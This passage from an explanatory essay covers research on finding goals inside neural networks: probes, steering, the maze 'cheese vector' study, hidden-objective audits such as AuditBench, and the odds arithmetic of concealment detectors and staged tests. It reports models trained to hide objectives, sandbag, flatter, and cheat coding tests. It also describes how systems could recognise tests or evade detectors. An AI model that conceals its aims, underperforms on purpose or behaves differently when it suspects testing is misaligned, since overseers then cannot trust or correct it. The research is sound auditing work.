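They give two reasons to expect the characters to supply most of the agency. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities a model already has, and reusing a character is an easy way to learn to behave like an assistant. They compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates.

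Both reasons could weaken as companies use more reinforcement learning. Networks that start from random weights can reach superhuman strength at chess and Go without studying human games, so a system can learn to pursue a goal without simulating a human character. The evidence on how much language models learn in post-training is mixed. In one study they struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, but in another, small models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

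Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues write that they had not "intuitively found" their model to be a worse guide by the end of the year, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. Wang and colleagues' work with o3-mini shows that reinforcement learning can bring out a bad character, but their training runs were narrow and the model had already been through ordinary post-training. A better test would be to give several copies of one pre-trained model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and check at each stage how well the Assistant's character predicts the system's behavior in unfamiliar situations.

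## 2023 to 2026: looking for goals inside trained systems

Goertzel hoped to read a young OpenCog's goals from its labelled GoalNodes. In a neural network, researchers must first find something that represents a goal and then show that it influences what the network does.

### Probes, steering and dictionaries

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether the pharmacy's system, a neural network, encodes whether a pharmacist will review an order. A common tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input. The inspector runs the system on many orders, half of them due for review, and records the activations at one layer. The inspector then trains the probe to tell the two halves apart and tests it on new orders.

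Say that only two activations matter, and that they are usually (3, 1) when a review is coming and (1, 1) when it is not. The probe might learn this weighted sum:

**score = 1 × first activation + 0 × second activation − 2**

The score is positive before a review and negative otherwise. If the probe is nearly always right on the new orders, the activations carry information about whether a review is coming. But the review is mentioned on the order form, and the network could pass that information from layer to layer without using it to choose a quantity.

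The inspector can test whether the network uses the signal by steering the network. The inspector subtracts the average activations without a review from the average with one, which gives (2, 0), and adds this difference to the activations while the system handles an order that nobody will review. If the system now places a full order where it would have placed a small one, the signal affects the choice.

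Kenneth Li and colleagues combined the two methods on a network trained to play the board game Othello, as the philosopher David Chalmers describes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They used probes to read from the network's activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the activation pattern for a black tile on one square to the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile better. This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone that the network represents the board.

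A probe can find only what the inspector thought to look for. Feature dictionaries, such as the sparse autoencoder that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-4o, avoid this by first learning a long list of features. Researchers then work out what each one responds to. These dictionaries have been less reliable than researchers hoped. According to *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, teams that applied them to the same model reported different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. The dictionaries also generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies. A feature's label is only a guess until steering supports it, like the names McDermott complained about.

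### The cheese channels

In 2023 a team supervised by Alex Turner looked for a goal inside one of the maze-solving agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese had always been within the five-by-five area of squares in the top right corner of the maze. When the researchers let it appear anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right.

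Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first studied the agent's behaviour. They took about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the top right corner, and tried to predict its choice from three distances. Their predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was near the fork or near the top right corner.

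One of the distances was measured in a straight line from the fork to the cheese. An agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly would consider only the number of steps along the path, but the straight-line distance seemed to matter even after the researchers had allowed for the number of steps. The evidence for this was weaker than for the other distances. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving the straight-line distance out of the calculation did not reduce accuracy.

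They then looked about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 grids, called channels, of 16 by 16 numbers each. In eleven of these channels, the researchers could see the high numbers move when they moved the cheese. To check that the channels really told the rest of the network where the cheese was, they replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze:

- If the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11 per cent of cases.
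- If the cheese was in a different place, it changed in 40 per cent of cases.

The difference shows that the channels affect the agent's choice mainly through the position of the cheese, but the 11 per cent suggests that they also carry something else.

The researchers could redirect the agent by changing one activation out of 32,768. When they set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze matching that activation's position. Cheese normally produces values of around 0.6 in that channel, so this was a far stronger signal than the network would receive in use. The agent was harder to send to places far from its usual route to the top right, and editing all eleven channels helped only slightly. Putting real cheese in the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network had other ways of tracking cheese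 that the researchers had not found.

In another experiment, they recorded the activations with and without cheese in the maze and subtracted one set from the other to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector while the agent was running, the median probability that it would turn towards the cheese at a fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the vector did almost nothing, though it should have made the agent seek cheese more strongly if the vector measured how much the agent wanted cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only when the cheese was in nearly the same place. The subtraction seems mostly to have stopped the agent from noticing cheese at one location.

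### What forecasters expected

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, invited readers to predict the results before they came out. Shard theory is the idea that training gives an agent several goals, each active in different situations. Turner told readers the type of network, its number of layers, how it had learned and where the cheese had been during training. The forecasters therefore had roughly the kind of knowledge that Goertzel claimed to have of OpenCog, and they had to commit to predictions.

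Two of the forecasters answered in detail. Both expected the agent to go to the cheese when it was close and to the top right otherwise, which is broadly what happened. One gave a reason based on the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so if it learned to reach nearby cheese in one corner, it should be able to do so elsewhere too. This forecaster had talked to the team about the results but tried to answer without using what they had learned.

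They did less well on the details. The same forecaster suggested that the cheese would stop influencing the agent beyond a sharp limit, perhaps five squares, but its influence fell off gradually with distance. The forecaster also expected straight-line distance to matter and path distance not to, but the evidence for path distance was stronger.

The two forecasters disagreed most on Turner's question of whether the team could easily send the agent to a range of destinations, in at least three quarters of mazes, by editing activations by hand. One gave a 75 per cent chance that this was impossible, and the other gave 7 per cent. The team partly succeeded, since a tiny edit could redirect the agent, but not to every place the researchers chose.

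After seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, Turner gave a 60 per cent chance that this kind of arithmetic could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. He cut this to 35 per cent when other vectors failed in the maze, then raised it to 65 per cent after further results. Steering has since become a common technique for language models, as the work on persona vectors shows, though a change in a model's writing is easier to demonstrate than a change in its values.

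Two forecasters are too few to measure anything, but their answers help show what each kind of knowledge was useful for. The architecture gave a reason to expect the agent to approach nearby cheese anywhere in the maze. Predicting that it would also head for the top right required knowing how it had been rewarded. Nobody could have identified channel 55 without examining the network's internals.

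### Belief or desire?

A reader of the maze study asked why Turner's team treated channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation. The channel might only encode a belief about where the cheese was. A hungry man who hears that the bakery has moved will walk to the new address, although his hunger has not changed.

Turner replied that motivation has to come down to simple operations, and that whatever draws the agent towards a place counts as part of its motivation to go there. The reader accepted this but doubted that editing beliefs would control a more capable agent, since an agent that makes complicated plans might respond to a changed belief in ways that nobody could foresee.

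The distinction matters because a belief, like the pharmacy's accurate stock records, can serve any goal. An agent that avoided cheese would need channel 55 as much as an agent that sought it.

Chalmers makes this the main problem for anyone who wants to read goals from a network. He points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition isn't enough, because the system could take different attitudes to it. Suppose the inspector finds that the pharmacy's system is representing "the hospital runs out of insulin":

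| Attitude | What the system would tend to do |
|---|---|
| It believes this is about to happen, and aims to prevent it | Order more insulin |
| It has this as a goal | Order less |
| It is supposing this, to work out what would follow | Make a plan, and leave tonight's order alone |

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to find out a system's attitudes as well as its concepts. He traces it to a puzzle that philosophers discussed in the 1970s. Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. In David Lewis's version, the interpreter knows every physical fact about the stranger. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but a developer can record nearly everything that happens in a neural network, so Lewis's version becomes a practical task. The facts Chalmers allows an interpreter to use include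 the network's weights, activations and history.

Philosophers have proposed two main ways to decide what an internal state represents. The first is by its causes, so a pattern that appears whenever a review is coming represents the review. The second is by its effects, so a pattern represents something if strengthening the pattern makes the system pursue that thing. Probes provide the first kind of evidence and steering provides the second, which is essential for identifying desires. Chalmers's rough rule is that a system desires an outcome when it acts in a way that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true.

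This rule is circular in the way Dennett described, since an observer needs to know the beliefs to infer the desires. Steering partly avoids this problem, because the inspector can change one belief and leave the rest alone. If the inspector makes the pharmacy's system represent a full stockroom, a system that aims to keep patients supplied should order less. If the inspector makes it represent an upcoming review and the order changes, the system's goal may depend on the pharmacist. But an edit can disturb more than the inspector intends, as happened with the channels in the maze, so one changed order would not be enough to identify the goal.

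Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought logger", which would list a system's important attitudes as they occur. For the pharmacy, part of the log might read:

- Goal: patients have enough insulin.
- Judgement (probability 0.9): a full order will supply them.
- Goal: place a full order.

Present methods are a long way from this, and Chalmers expected the project to take decades. Researchers can find and edit some of the activity behind a language model's statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so that its answers place the tower in Rome and its travel advice includes flying there. But the edited model may not name the Eiffel Tower when someone mentions Rome and asks for a tower, which suggests that the edit changed something narrower than a belief. The method also works on only one fact at a time, and researchers have used it on knowledge, not goals. Probes are similarly limited,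 because each proposition usually needs its own probe. Jiahai Feng and colleagues have built more flexible probes that can combine a name and a country into "Greg lives in Italy", but someone still has to choose the categories beforehand.

Like Dennett, he thinks the project can go ahead before anyone decides whether machines have minds. In the sense he needs, even a thermostat has the goal of keeping the temperature at 70 degrees.

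### Which goal gives way

A list of goals would still leave out how they combine. The maze agent pursued both the cheese and the corner, and predicting its path required knowing when one would outweigh the other. In 2026 several researchers called for a science of model intentions to study how goals interact. They distinguish a model's intention in a particular task from the lasting structure behind it, which includes its drives, its standards of good and bad, and its priorities when these conflict.

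Suppose that two pharmacy systems both value supplying patients and winning approval. System C gives supply a weight of 2 and approval a weight of 1, and system D has the weights the other way round. On an ordinary day, the order that helps patients also pleases the pharmacist, so both systems place it. Now suppose a larger order would raise the probability of supplying everyone by 0.3, but lower the probability of approval by 0.4. The change in each system's score is

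**C: 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 = +0.2**

**D: 1 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.5**

C places the larger order and D does not. An inspector who knew only that both systems had both goals could not have predicted the difference.

The proposal's main example is to reconstruct a model's "constitution", meaning the priorities it actually follows, and compare it with the written principles its developer used in training. Researchers would infer these priorities from the model's behaviour, explanations and internal states. They would also set up situations in which the candidate motives lead to different actions, as with C and D, because training on written principles does not rule out other motives.

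The proposal acknowledges that the real structure may not fit into words like "drive" and "value". A model's tendency to flatter, for example, might mix a wish for approval with uncertainty and obedience in a way that no short description captures. The proposal also aims to separate lasting motives from accidents, such as a meaningless string of characters that makes a model misbehave. So far it is a research programme, and existing models of how language models weigh their values have mostly relied on behaviour rather than internal evidence.

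One commenter on the proposal preferred a smaller target, because mapping all of a model's motives could become very messy. The commenter's group starts from a particular piece of misbehaviour and asks whether a bad motive caused it. In the pharmacy, investigators might find that the system has tried to buy every box of insulin in the region. They would ask whether it was protecting its own patients, seeking praise for a full stockroom or misreading a decimal point. They could rerun the same night with a clearer decimal point, or with no prospect of praise, and see which change stopped the order. They could use the system's written reasoning to help decide which reruns to try first.

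### Planting an objective and looking for it

These methods are of little use to the hospital unless they work on a system that hides its aims. Researchers can't easily test this on ordinary models because they don't know what, if anything, those models are hiding, so they plant something in a model and ask other people to find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers would be scored, and trained it to conceal this when questioned. Four teams of auditors who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. In a similar experiment later that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Auditors who could only send the models text and read the replies failed to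 identify them.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that this sort of concealment can fail against determined people. The result doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped, since each team also had its own skills and ideas. Nor can the same team replay the game with different tools to find out, because it would already know the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. They also built many more targets. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and secretly trying to make users emotionally attached. For each behaviour, they trained four versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, which makes 56 models:

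1. They planted the behaviour in one of two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 sample conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which a model had behaved that way.
2. They trained every model not to confess, because many admitted to the behaviour when someone simply asked. One method gave the model examples of answers that kept the secret. A tougher method also penalised answers that gave it away.

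The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. They ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. The table shows some of the results.

| Extra tool | Uses internals? | Success rate |
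|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The target continues plain text, outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| The investigator chooses the first words of the target's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of standard safety tests | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, a helper model wrote many different prompts for the investigator. Without those prompts, the three tools added nothing, partly because the investigator rarely used them well.

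Tools that examined or changed the model's activations did worse than the best of the other tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. The investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone on models that had the tougher training.

The models' internals did contain useful information. Some of the targets were skeptical of new AI laws, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one such model, the investigator found the behaviour in one run out of 16 by chatting. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because features connected with regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, it succeeded in 14. Another target had learned to cheat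 on impossible coding tasks by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. The gap may shrink with better investigators. Misleading evidence is a separate problem. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing those faults. Summaries of safety tests led it to look for self-preservation, which it otherwise almost never considered. This expectation about what a dangerous AI would want made it miss behaviours that it usually found by chatting with the model.

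In these audits, knowing how a model was trained could help an auditor choose a better tool. Asking a model to continue plain text worked best on models that had learned from documents, where it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, presumably because it resembled how they had learned the behaviour. On models that had learned from conversations and had the tougher training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

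The benchmark covers habits as well as goals. A model that becomes more cheerful during a conversation has a planted behaviour, but it may not be trying to achieve anything. Identifying a behaviour also doesn't explain it. An auditor who found that the pharmacy's system favoured one manufacturer would still have to learn whether the system aimed to help that manufacturer or had only copied a former buyer's routine.

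### What a silent detector is worth

Suppose that a company sells the hospital a detector for concealed aims. In the company's tests, it caught 90 per cent of concealing systems and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of friendly ones. The hospital runs it on the pharmacy's system and it stays silent. A friendly system produces this result 95 per cent of the time and a concealing one 10 per cent of the time, so the odds that the system is friendly rise from 9 to 1 to about 86 to 1:

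**9/1 × 95/10 = 85.5/1**

The thousand approved orders had not changed the odds. If the detector had raised an alarm, the odds would have fallen to 1 to 2. The error rates and starting odds are invented.

To measure the 90 per cent, the company needed systems that it knew were concealing something, and the practical way to get them is to plant the concealed aim. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning tends to change a small and recognisable part of a network. The method of planting can also make a large difference. On average, their tools succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours.

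If the detector caught only 22 per cent of systems whose concealment had developed naturally, its silence would mean much less:

**9/1 × 95/78 ≈ 11/1**

The hospital doesn't know which rate applies. If it thinks 90 and 22 per cent are equally likely, a concealing system has a 44 per cent chance of escaping detection, the average of 10 and 78. The odds when the detector flags nothing are then about 19 to 1, much closer to the pessimistic answer than the optimistic one, because most concealing systems that escape detection do so when the detector is poor.

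The 5 per cent false-alarm rate matters too, especially after an alarm. If the detector wrongly flags 20 per cent of friendly systems in real hospitals, the odds after an alarm would be 2 to 1 in favour of friendliness instead of 2 to 1 against. AuditBench cannot be used to measure this rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. Measuring it requires models that are known to be friendly, and these are at least as hard to certify as concealing ones.

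A second detector would help only if it failed on different systems. If two independent detectors with the company's error rates both found nothing, the odds against a concealed aim would rise to about 812 to 1. If both had been trained on the same planted cases, they might both miss whatever those cases left out, and the second negative result would add little. Developers can also make a good detector unreliable by training a system until the detector no longer flags it. This training might remove the concealed aim, or it might cause the network to represent the aim in a form the detector can't recognise.

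### Systems that recognise a test

The hospital could try a more direct approach and stage a fake unsupervised night, with an imitation budget and no real suppliers. A friendly system will order sensibly. A concealing system will too, if it recognises the test. Let *q* be the probability that it does so, and suppose that it gives itself away whenever it doesn't. After one good night, the odds are

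**9/q to 1**

If a concealing system would see through the test half the time, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1. If it would see through the test 90 per cent of the time, they rise only to 10 to 1. If it always would, the odds do not change, as with the pharmacists' reviews.

More fake nights do not necessarily solve the problem. If the system had an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising each one, ten good nights would raise the odds to about 26 to 1. But if a single clue, such as suppliers that never telephone, revealed them all, the odds would still be 10 to 1. If fake nights were rare, a system that could not tell them from real ones could misbehave on about one night in a hundred and still have a 90 per cent chance of passing all ten tests.

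Recognising a test is a skill, so the hospital can measure part of this directly. It can show the system a mixture of real and staged records and reward it for sorting them correctly. If the system does no better than chance despite the reward, the staged nights become more convincing. But a system that is hiding something might fail the sorting task on purpose, and Taylor's auditors could not detect that sort of underperformance from outside.

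Inspection might help here. In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues took a model that recognised evaluations and used steering to make it act as it would in deployment. The pharmacy's inspector could look for a signal that means "this is a test", weaken it, and run the fake night again. If the system's orders got worse, the hospital would have learned something it could not have learned from any number of ordinary tests. If they stayed the same, the system might be friendly, or the inspector might have weakened the wrong signal. To tell these apart, the inspector would first need to show that the edit makes the system treat a test as real, for example by checking whether it starts to warn staff about shortages it had ignored as imaginary.
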